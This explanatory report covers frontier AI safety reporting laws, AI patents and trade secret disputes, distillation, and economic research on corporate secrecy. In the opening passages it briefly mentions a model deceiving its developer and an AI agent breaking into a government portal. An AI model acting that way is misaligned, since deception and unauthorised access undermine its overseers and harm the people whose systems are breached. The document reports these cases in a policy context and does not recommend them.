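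California companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow, covering certain deaths and injuries, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent's break-in to a government portal may not qualify if no one is hurt.

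New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's law, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Unlike those two laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The AI policy newsletter Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI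 companies, so the companies could no longer choose who examines them.

### How AI rules compare with drug-trial rules

| Duty | American drug trials | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before testing | Within 21 days of enrolling the first patient | None for individual tests |
| Deadline for results | Normally a year after the last data on the main outcome | On release of the model, in California |
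| Unfavourable results | The sponsor must post them | California requires a summary of risk assessments and forbids misleading statements, but does not require a list of every test |
| Serious incidents | The sponsor tells the FDA within 15 days if a reaction is serious and unexpected, or 7 if it is fatal or life-threatening | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from 2027, and 2 to 15 days under the EU code |
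| Maximum penalty | More than $10,000 a day | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million in New York, then $3 million for repeat violations; in the EU, 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The lack of registration is probably the largest gap. An AI developer can run many safety tests and describe only the most reassuring ones, much as SmithKline Beecham did with its measures of paroxetine, and readers will not know what is missing. Developers run tests constantly while they train a model, so registering all of them would be impractical. But they could register the few tests they will use to decide whether to release it, together with the result that would make them stop.

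Published safety policies already do part of this by naming thresholds in advance. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the July models shows why that isn't enough. A company that also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold can resolve doubts in its own favor, and outsiders will struggle to object without the evidence.

AI developers face shorter deadlines than drug companies, as they should, because a result that arrived a year late would often concern an outdated model. However, the deadlines mostly start when a company releases a model publicly, and the incident at Hugging Face happened during an internal test. California's confidential reports on internal use may alert officials to such dangers, but they will not help other companies or the public.

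Only the European fines are large enough to worry a leading developer. A company with €30 billion in annual sales could owe up to €900 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million for a violation in California. Whether officials ever impose fines may matter more than the maximum amount. Drug companies have faced possible daily fines under American law since 2007, yet the results of many trials are still missing from the registry.

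## Patents, trade secrets and leaks in AI

Safety laws in California and the European Union let AI developers withhold trade secrets from the public, but competitors may learn those secrets anyway. Patents protect AI developers less than they protect drug companies. Stolen methods are also easier to use in AI than in chipmaking, where a rival first needs a factory.

### When is a training method more than mathematics?

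American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected patents on using a computer as a go-between to make sure both sides of a financial deal could pay. It ruled that using a go-between was an abstract idea and that doing it with an ordinary computer added nothing inventive. Courts now ask whether a patent claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether the rest of the claim adds enough to make it patentable.

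This test is awkward for AI, because training a neural network consists of a very long series of calculations. One Google application concerned "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns a new task gets worse at an old one. Researchers at DeepMind, including Guillaume Desjardins, had published a remedy in December 2016. They estimated how much each weight mattered for the old task, then discouraged changes to the important ones. In simplified form, training minimises this quantity:

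error on the new task + λ × Σ *I*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *w*ᵢ is the current value of a weight, *o*ᵢ is its value after the old task, and *I*ᵢ is its importance for that task. λ determines how strongly training protects the old knowledge.

The Patent Office's appeal board objected that the claims in Google's application were abstract. In September 2025 a panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, overturned the objection, calling it "troubling", according to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025). The panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics, but found that the method improved how the model itself worked, since the model kept its old abilities and the system needed less storage. In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, Kim (2025) told patent examiners to take the decision into account.

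Kim, a deputy commissioner at the office, wrote that the changes were not intended to announce any new practice, but patent lawyers disagreed. Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math* calls the decision a "material shift", and Bloomberg Law's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reports that the office was treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years.

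Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, pointed out that the decision did not give Google its patent, because the panel left in place a separate objection that the invention was obvious. Courts also don't have to follow the Patent Office. In April 2025 the federal appeals court for patent cases rejected several Recentive Analytics patents that applied ordinary machine learning to scheduling live events and television programmes. A new training method is easier to defend than a new use for an old one, but a developer that publishes its method in a patent could still lose the patent in court.

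### Finding out who uses a method

Even a valid patent is of little use if its owner cannot tell who is infringing it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advises companies choosing between a patent and a trade secret for AI to consider whether they could detect infringement. For example, a competitor could use DeepMind's method for reducing forgetting inside its own data centre. Its customers would notice only that the model had kept its old abilities, which could have many other causes. Even with the model's weights, an investigator might not be able to prove which training method had produced them.

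An American company that sues can demand internal documents from its opponent, but it first needs credible grounds for the lawsuit. American law lets a patent owner act against imported goods made with a patented process, but in 2003 an appeals court limited this right to physical goods. The owner may therefore have no case against a company that trains a model abroad and offers it over the internet.

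Companies still patent AI on a large scale. The United States granted more than 32,000 patents in the main class for AI in 2025, compared with 426 in 2008, according to Bloomberg Law's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026). The article reports only 53 lawsuits over such patents in 2025 but predicts many more, since lawsuits over software often come years after the products. The number could also be small because infringement is hard to detect, in which case there may never be many lawsuits over training methods.

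AI hardware has already produced a large patent case. Singular Computing, a company founded by the computer scientist Joseph Bates, accused Google of copying his designs in its AI chips. The trial began in January 2024, and Insurance Journal's *Google Settles AI-Related Chip Patent Lawsuit That Sought $1.67B* (2024) reports that the two sides settled that month. Singular had an internal email in which Google's Jeff Dean wrote that Bates's ideas could be "really well suited" to what Google was developing. Google replied that its chip designers had never met Bates and that its technology was different. The difference in technology was the more important argument, because independent invention defeats a trade secret claim but not a patent claim.

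### Google's Transformer patent

Google filed its first patent application for the Transformer on 23 May 2017, 20 days before its researchers published their paper. It has since received several patents, including *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020).

The first claim in that patent covers computers that run a particular kind of neural network. The network produces a sequence, such as a sentence, one piece at a time, and at each step it looks back over earlier positions using "self-attention". For each position it calculates three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. Comparing the query with a key shows how relevant that position is. In the published paper, the share of attention that position *i* receives is

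*a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *q* is the query, *k*ᵢ is the key for position *i*, and *d* is the length of these lists. The network then adds up the values, each multiplied by its share. If the scaled comparisons for three earlier words come to 2, 1 and 0, the words receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention.

The claim is broader than this formula because it requires queries, keys and values but does not specify how the network must combine them. It also does not require the separate encoder that the original Transformer used to read the text it was translating. It may therefore cover GPT-style models, which have no such encoder, although a court could interpret it more narrowly. The claim also covers running a model, so a company could infringe it each time its chatbot answers a question.

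Google could easily find users of the Transformer. OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-4 is a Transformer model, and anyone can inspect the design of an open-weight model. Yet there is no publicly known lawsuit or paid licence involving Google's Transformer patent. The Canadian register's entry for the version granted to Google (2023) does not advertise a licence, but companies often license patents privately.

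Google has several likely reasons not to sue. It released its Transformer code under a licence that lets users of the code use the relevant patents, and that protection ends for anyone who sues over the code. A company that wrote its own version may not have this protection, but it could defend itself in other ways. The patent lists earlier papers on attention, going back to 2014, which a defendant could use to argue that the invention was obvious. The defendant could also raise *Alice*, or countersue with patents of its own. Google also owns part of Anthropic, one of the most obvious targets.

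The Transformer patent may still be useful to Google as a deterrent, as patents are to chipmakers with expensive factories. In *How the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office can help America*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), described the company as the leader in patented generative AI, including "some of the seminal inventions in the field". The Transformer patent should last until May 2038 if Google keeps paying the fees.

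OpenAI promised in 2024 to use its patents only defensively. A patent lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024) took this as a sign that the company was preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from firms that exist to enforce patents. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, said in Hemmadi's *Publish or profit* (2024) that part of him found patents "kind of silly", but he had applied for one because it could help prevent lawsuits.

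### The trade secret cases

AI companies therefore depend mainly on trade secrets. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that more companies are suing over trade secrets because other protection is weak and competition for engineers is fierce. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that information that is already known cannot be a trade secret, but that outsiders can't tell whether a company's claim is justified unless the company discloses the information.

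In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok model to bring them to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI and had instead pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

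xAI tried again with new allegations about how OpenAI had recruited Li. In June Lin dismissed the case a second time and did not allow another attempt. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". A company that loses researchers to a competitor therefore needs evidence that the competitor encouraged or used a theft, and most of that evidence is in the competitor's possession.

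Prosecutors had better evidence against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, because he had copied files. They said he began taking them about three years after he joined Google in 2019, while a Chinese technology start-up was trying to hire him. The thousands of pages he took described the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

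In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage half of the verdict. He found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). By comparison, a former TSMC engineer in Taiwan received ten years. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

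Another large dispute concerns consumer devices rather than training methods. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, and OpenAI countersued in November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI accuses Apple of learning OpenAI's hardware plans from someone who had returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI. Apple denies this and says OpenAI is already under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

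### Staff who can leave at any time

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, so they are subject to the state's long-standing ban on most noncompete agreements. Since 2024 the ban has applied even to agreements signed in other states.

Employers in California also generally can't stop a former employee from joining a rival just by arguing that the person would inevitably use their secrets. A federal appeals court in Chicago accepted that argument in 1995, when it temporarily barred a former PepsiCo manager from a job at Quaker, but a California court rejected it in 2002. An employer in California generally has to show that someone took or used a secret, or is threatening to.

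A researcher can therefore leave a company and join a competitor immediately. The law still forbids disclosing the old employer's secrets, but these are hard to separate from general skill. For example, a researcher who knows that an approach failed at one company will not suggest it at the next, even if they never mention the failed experiment.

This makes secrecy less effective in California, but it may also make companies more secretive internally. A company that cannot keep its staff from leaving can limit what each of them knows, but researchers who don't know about a colleague's method cannot improve it. Companies can also pay people to stay. Google spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, the first inventor named on the Transformer patent. Less than two years later, in June 2026, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to the technology site Noqta.

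Employers have more power in London. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompete agreements there to keep some researchers, on full pay, from working for competitors for up to a year. AI changes every few months, so much of what a researcher knows may be obsolete after a year away, and in the meantime a skilled person does no useful work for anyone.

### How methods get out

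Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that training methods are hard to contain because a valuable insight may fit into a single sentence. A stolen copy of a leading model, by contrast, would be a file of several terabytes, which a company has some chance of noticing as it leaves. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company developed its technology. Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, thinks insights about training also often move between companies in researchers' heads.

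Competitors can also find a method for themselves, especially once they know it exists. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but kept the details of the training secret. It also hid the model's raw reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with open weights, and described its training in a paper. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

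After that, every other developer could read a working recipe. One company's open-weight release can end a secret for the whole industry, even if the original inventor wanted to keep it. Limited releases can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public.

| Route | What gets out | What the developer can do |
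|---|---|---|
| Staff who change jobs | Ideas, experience and knowledge of failures | Pay them to stay, or limit what they know |
| Copied files or hacking | Documents, code or weights | Improve security, sue or call the police |
| Independent discovery | The method or something similar | Nothing, unless it has a patent |
| Another company's open release | The weights and often much of the method | Nothing, unless it has a patent |
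| Distillation | Some abilities, but not the original weights | Block accounts and hide the model's reasoning |

### Distillation by Chinese companies

Companies routinely distil their own models by training a cheaper model on a larger one's answers. Doing this with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published evidence in early 2026 that others were distilling their models. Anthropic's report was the most detailed. According to Toner, it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

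If the answers in these 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they would contain about 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many, so distilled answers could not replace that first stage of training. But they could be valuable in later training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples from R1 and V3, one-twentieth of 16 million, to teach smaller models to reason, though many of Anthropic's answers may have been far less useful than those examples.

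The evidence comes mainly from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic can see which accounts asked which questions, but it has to infer who was behind them and cannot see what happened to the answers. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation when R1 came out. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that its web data might have included some text from OpenAI's models.

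Toner considers the evidence of distillation strong, but she doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies have kept up. They also have talented researchers, and some may have obtained secrets by hacking or from insiders. R1 fits her view, since Chen credited DeepSeek with finding core ideas itself, and copied answers could not have given DeepSeek V3's efficient design.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The legal case is less clear, because the customer has paid for the answers and a company can hardly call what it sells to the public a secret. Critics told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on open-weight models, including those that weren't distilled from a competitor's model. OpenAI and Anthropic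 would gain from such restrictions, which is a reason to want more detailed evidence than they have published.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

How long open-weight models take to match closed ones gives some idea of how long secrets last. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months since 2023. It combined scores from many tests into a single index, then measured how long open-weight models took to reach the same scores as closed ones. The estimate depends on the method. Epoch's November 2024 study found gaps of 5 to 22 months on individual tests.

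The time between a model's release and an open-weight model matching it can be much shorter than the time its secrets last. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the first open-weight models to match GPT-4, came out in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release but 23 months after OpenAI finished training it. Meta may also have matched GPT-4's scores with quite different methods, in which case some of OpenAI's secrets were still safe.

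The gap can also be longer than the time a method stays secret, because a developer that learns the method still needs chips, data and months of training before it can release a model. Chinese developers have had trouble buying the best chips. Developers can also train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at other work, which makes test scores less reliable. Finally, the gap only covers open-weight models, and closed competitors may have learned the same secret much earlier without disclosing it.

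Sara Hooker, then head of research at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Hemmadi in 2024 that closed models had a larger lead in images and sound than in text. Companies had developed text models while they were still publishing their research, and image and sound models mostly after they had stopped. The difference in leads is what one would expect if secrecy slowed outsiders down. But image and sound models also need different data, and open-weight developers may have started with text because more customers wanted it.

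### What are a few months worth?

A lead of a few months can be worth a lot of money to an AI company. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models selling for 70 to 90% less than closed models of equal ability. Once an open-weight model catches up, a closed developer has to cut its price, release something better or persuade customers to pay for convenience and trust.

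Suppose a model earns $300 million a month until an open-weight model matches it, and $100 million a month afterwards. If secrecy delays the match by three months, it earns the company an extra 3 × (300 − 100) = $600 million, which would outweigh a good deal of lost goodwill among researchers. But if competitors would have needed those three months to get chips and train a model anyway, secrecy earns the company nothing. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much of the delay comes from secrecy.

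This calculation leaves out the resources outsiders spend repeating a company's experiments. Hooker argued that secrecy could be especially damaging in AI because the field still had a small pool of closely connected researchers, and thought it could set some areas back by decades. R1 came out four months after o1, which suggests that her estimate is too pessimistic for methods that well-funded competitors want badly. It may be more realistic for topics that only a few academics study.

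Competitors can usually get around secrecy sooner than academics can. A wealthy company can hire someone who knows the method or pay for enough experiments to rediscover it. A university laboratory can seldom do either and may have to wait until somebody publishes, so a secret that gives a company only a short lead over its competitors can keep the method from academics for much longer.

Toner argues that companies could tell the public much more without giving up this lead. She wants them to disclose what their tests show, what goals they train models to pursue, why they think their precautions are sufficient, and how much AI is speeding up their own research. She thinks this information overlaps very little with trade secrets. That is convincing for most test results, but less so for the speed of research, because Anthropic later removed much of METR's evidence on it as commercially sensitive.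 She also suggests disclosing that kind of information to the government or to an auditor working inside the company under a confidentiality agreement.

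## Surveys and natural experiments on secrecy

Nobody knows how much of an AI developer's lead comes from secrecy, but economists have studied secrecy in other industries for decades. They have asked research managers how companies protect inventions, traced who uses companies' scientific papers, and compared companies before and after a change in the law. This work covers many firms, so its findings depend less on the peculiarities of one inventor or product.

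### Asking research managers

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the 1983 Yale survey, in which 650 research managers in 130 lines of business rated ways of protecting an invention from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new products, patents averaged 4.3 and secrecy 3.6, well below lead time (5.4) and good sales or service (5.6). For new processes, secrecy (4.3) scored higher than patents (3.5).

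Drugs were the main exception. Product patents scored 6.5 in that industry, and among the 18 industries with the most responses, it was the only one in which a majority of managers rated product patents above every alternative. Levin and colleagues asked managers to describe their whole industry so that nobody had to disclose their own company's practices. But managers with the same opinion may have given different scores, and the survey left out companies without publicly traded shares, including most start-ups.

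Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, made the answers easier to interpret by asking for percentages. In their 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, managers of 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories estimated the share of their recent innovations that each method had effectively protected. Managers chose one of five ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, so an answer of "10% through 40%" counted as 25. A score of 50 means that the method protected about half of the average laboratory's innovations, where the total includes innovations the company never tried to protect that way.

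| Industry | Laboratories | Secrecy | Patents | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New products** | | | | |
| Drugs | 49 | 54 | 50 | 50 |
| Basic chemicals | 35 | 48 | 39 | 38 |
| Semiconductors | 18 | 60 | 27 | 53 |
| All industries | 1,118 | 51 | 35 | 53 |
| **New processes** | | | | |
| Drugs | 48 | 68 | 36 | 36 |
| Basic chemicals | 35 | 58 | 30 | 26 |
| Semiconductors | 18 | 58 | 23 | 48 |
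| All industries | 1,087 | 51 | 23 | 38 |

Drug companies often use both secrecy and patents for the same drug, which may help explain why they rated secrecy as highly as patents. The scores also count innovations without considering their value. If patents protect only a tenth of a company's innovations, but that tenth earns most of its profits, patents will get a low score even though the company depends heavily on them. Companies with annual sales of at least $500 million gave patents the highest score of any protection for new drugs.

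The semiconductor scores come from only 18 laboratories. If their answers varied as much as those in the whole survey, each score has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap between secrecy and lead time for new chips could easily be due to chance, but the 33-point gap between secrecy and patents is too large for that.

Secrecy seems to have become much more important between the two surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in the 33 industries that both surveys covered. Secrecy was not among the top two methods of protecting new products in any of these industries in 1983, but it was in 24 of them in 1994. The surveys used different scales and somewhat different lists of methods, so only the rankings are comparable. However, secrecy also came far ahead of patents in a separate government pilot survey of 236 firms in 1995. Cohen and colleagues did not know what caused the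 change, though they suspected stronger competition.

The managers' reasons for not patenting were consistent with greater secrecy. When asked about the last invention they had decided not to patent, 65% said competitors could have legally invented around a patent, and 47% said an application would have disclosed too much. In an interview, a chemical executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?"

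The most recent large survey comes from the US Census Bureau. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (*Innovation and Appropriability*, 2023) used its data for 2008 to 2015, which represent American businesses with at least five employees. About 95% of firms said that patents on inventions were not important to them, and firms on average rated trade secrets higher. Most of these firms do little or no research, so the 95% figure is weak evidence about laboratories like those in the Carnegie survey. Mezzanotti and Simcoe report that fewer than 2% of companies patent, but that those companies account for over 90% of private research spending. Larger companies made more use of every kind of protection, while a company's age made no clear difference.

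None of these surveys shows how frontier AI developers protect their research. The Yale and Carnegie surveys covered only manufacturing. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, just as the Census data end. Google may have answered the Census questions, but the published results do not separate AI from the rest of information technology. Changes in the law could also make secrecy more attractive than it was in 1994. American patent applications now normally become public after 18 months, *Alice* has made software patents riskier, and since 2016 companies have been able to sue over trade secrets under federal law.

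### Less science, or more secrecy?

Companies that value secrecy more may publish fewer papers. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* follows more than 4,000 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. Over that period, the average number of papers from companies that published at all fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that did little science, but companies already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, from about 19 papers a year to about 14 a decade later. The fall was concentrated in the best journals and the most cited papers.

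IBM published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626 a year. In 1989, it began requiring its scientists to earn between a quarter and half of their performance points from patents. Its researchers may therefore have written fewer papers because they were busy with patents, which also make research public, rather than because IBM wanted more secrecy.

In the study, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi used share prices to test whether companies' willingness to publish had changed. They reasoned that if publishing had greater drawbacks for companies than before, a scientific reputation would be harder to build, so companies that already had one should have become more valuable. Instead, investors came to value a company's past papers less, while valuing its patents about as much as before. The economists took this as evidence that companies were benefiting less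 from their own science. But investors might also have valued papers less because competitors were making better use of them.

Later research supports that possibility. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied 800,000 papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015. They counted how often patents cited these papers, and whether each patent belonged to the company that had published the paper or to a rival. Citations from rivals that sold similar products counted for more. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

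ln(papers) = β × ln(own citations) + γ × ln(rivals' citations) + company effect + year effect

The full version also accounts for research spending and patents. In a 2020 draft, Arora and colleagues estimated β at 0.069 and γ at −0.076. A company publishes about 5% more papers if its own patents cite its science twice as often (2^0.069 = 1.05), and about 5% fewer if its rivals' patents do (2^−0.076 = 0.95).

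Good science attracts rivals, and a promising field can lead all companies to do more research at once. Either would hide some of the discouraging effect of rivals' citations on a company's research. Arora and colleagues therefore used state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some rivals and led them to patent more for reasons unrelated to the company's own science. With this method, a doubling of rivals' citations was associated with about 10% fewer papers from the company.

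They did not claim to have proved cause and effect. They also used papers to measure research, so their data could not distinguish a company that did just as much science but hid more of it from one that closed a laboratory. In either case, outsiders would have less to build on.

Rivals' patents cited companies' science about as often as the companies' own patents did in 1990, and about twice as often in 2015, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Universities may also have contributed to the decline. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that companies benefited from hiring people with university training but did less research of their own when universities produced more inventions. Start-ups that sell those inventions may be competing with the companies' own laboratories.

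### What companies gain from publishing

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked young biologists about all the job offers they had received. When he compared offers to the same person, he found that employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered lower salaries. Comparing the salaries of different scientists makes it hard to measure how much pay they give up to publish, because the best scientists can often get both high pay and permission to publish.

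Stern's sample was small and covered only one field. Jobs that allow publishing may also have other attractions, such as more interesting work or clever colleagues. AI researchers who moved from universities to industry published less and their pay rose steeply, but their new employers were also paying for scarce skills, so the rise doesn't show how much they valued publishing.

A company can also benefit when outsiders build on its papers. In 1986 two IBM researchers, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, discovered a material that conducted electricity without resistance at an unusually high temperature. Sixteen IBM patents cited their paper directly, and another 563 cited research by outsiders that built on it. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron 2025) estimates that the sixteen patents were worth $146 million to IBM and the others $1.9 billion. IBM might have made some of those inventions anyway,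 but a count of direct citations would have missed most of the possible benefit.

Shvadron then studied 164,516 papers that 1,522 American companies published between 1990 and 2012. Better discoveries attract more follow-up and also lead to more patents, so he could not simply compare papers that outsiders had built on with papers they had ignored. Instead, he relied on how printed journals grouped papers. Editors usually put papers into issues more or less at random, and readers were more likely to pick up an issue with a famous author in it. A company's paper could therefore attract extra readers just because of the other papers in the same issue.

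He estimates that doubling the outside research that followed from a paper raised its company authors' chance of publishing again from about 50% to 59%, and their chance of filing a patent at least five years later from about 30% to 37%. They were also more likely to be publishing for the same company ten years later, which suggests that outside recognition did not simply help them leave. Companies gained more when they had related patents and when few others had explored the field.

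These estimates are much larger than those from a simple comparison of papers. Shvadron suggests that readers who found a paper by chance may have come from other fields and brought unusually useful ideas. The exact sizes are therefore uncertain, particularly now that few researchers read printed journals. He also compared only published papers, so he measured the value of more attention, not the value of publishing a result rather than keeping it secret.

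Shvadron's findings are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues. When a company publishes a discovery, it informs both university groups, whose follow-up work may give the company new ideas, and competitors, who may use the discovery to take its customers.

### When governments changed the rules

Papers and patents contain little information about secret research, so economists have looked for cases where governments made companies more or less secretive for reasons that had little to do with the companies.

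During the Second World War, the US patent office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, most often in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from granting the patent and barred the inventor from describing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. Bell Labs later feared that the transistor would get such an order. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

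Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) compared companies and technologies that the orders had affected to different degrees. The orders kept sensitive inventions out of public view, but they also held back commercial use and later inventions by others. The affected companies moved their patenting into other fields until at least 1960. A few years of secrecy thus seem to have had effects that lasted much longer, as with the genes that only Celera had sequenced.

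The orders withheld patents as well as information, so some companies may have changed fields because they had lost legal protection rather than access to other people's ideas. Officials also chose the inventions that mattered most to the war, and demand for many of these would have changed sharply in 1945 even without secrecy.

The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 had the opposite effect, because its 18-month rule made most patent applications public about two years sooner on average. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, since Europe already had the 18-month rule. After the change, other inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Very similar patents became less common and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were wasting less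 effort repeating others' work.

Companies in fields where patents had previously stayed hidden longer also increased their research spending. A delay one standard deviation longer, a typical difference between companies, was associated with a 4% increase. Hegde and Luo (2018) found that companies licensed biomedical inventions about ten months sooner after the change.

But inventions also filed in Europe had never stayed secret for long, since anyone could read the European application. Some of the additional citations may have appeared only because American inventors and examiners noticed the American document. The act also took effect at the end of 2000, as the technology boom was collapsing, which makes changes in research spending harder to interpret.

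Kim and Valentine (2021) separated the effect of learning from rivals' earlier disclosures from the effect of having to disclose. Companies became more innovative when their rivals revealed more, and less innovative when they revealed more to their rivals. Most companies did both, so much of these effects would cancel out in an average across all companies. The study relied largely on patents, so it could miss inventions that companies kept secret once patenting meant earlier publication.

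### Stronger trade secret laws

American states adopted a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, at different times from the early 1980s. The act made trade secret protection clearer and extended it to information a company was not yet using, such as the results of unfinished research. Ivan Png's *Secrecy and Patents* treats a product as a bundle of technologies, some easy to reverse-engineer and some easy to invent around. A company decides separately how to protect each one, so a better trade secret law should lead it to patent only the technologies it cannot hide well.

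Png compared companies in states that had adopted the act with companies in states that had not yet. The act was associated with about 39% fewer patents after one year, and with smaller reductions in later years. This does not necessarily mean that companies did less research. In a separate study, Png found that stronger trade secret protection was associated with more research spending, but only among large companies and those in high-technology industries.

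The main weakness is that legislators did not adopt the act at random. They might have adopted it because companies in their state were already moving towards secrecy, although Png tried to allow for this by using the states' adoption of other model laws. Many companies also do research in several states, so it is hard to tell which state's law protected a particular secret.

Some state courts went further and let employers block job changes because of "inevitable" disclosure, as in the PepsiCo case. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) examined this doctrine in *Trade Secrets* by comparing changes in inventors' patenting in the affected states with changes elsewhere over the same years. Innovation fell in the states that had given employers more power.

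Part of the fall came from companies replacing patents with secrecy, which is easy to mistake for a fall in innovation when studying patents. But the economists thought inventors had also lost a reason to do visibly good work, because it was less likely to lead to a job elsewhere. They found no support for the more familiar explanation that ideas stopped mixing because fewer people changed employers.

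### Why the findings conflict

Png's results suggest that stronger protection can encourage a company to do more research, while those of Contigiani and colleagues suggest that it can make the company's inventors less productive. Both may be right. A law that protects documents and recipes makes an invention more profitable. If the law also keeps people from leaving, the company may get the same benefit, but its staff may have less reason to excel.

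Other disagreements between studies arise because they measured different groups' research. Secrecy can increase a company's own research by keeping the results from rivals, while slowing everyone else's. Most of the evidence that access helps concerns outsiders, including the American chemists who licensed seized German patents, the small firms that used Bell's patents after 1956 and the researchers who waited for Celera's genes. These studies could not fully measure how much less research companies would have done if they had expected to lose their protection every time.

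The balance also depends on how much each invention builds on earlier ones. Levin and colleagues thought the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s might not have advanced so quickly under strong protection, because engineers kept improving on one another's work. Protecting an invention that is useful mainly on its own, as many drugs are, hinders other inventors less.

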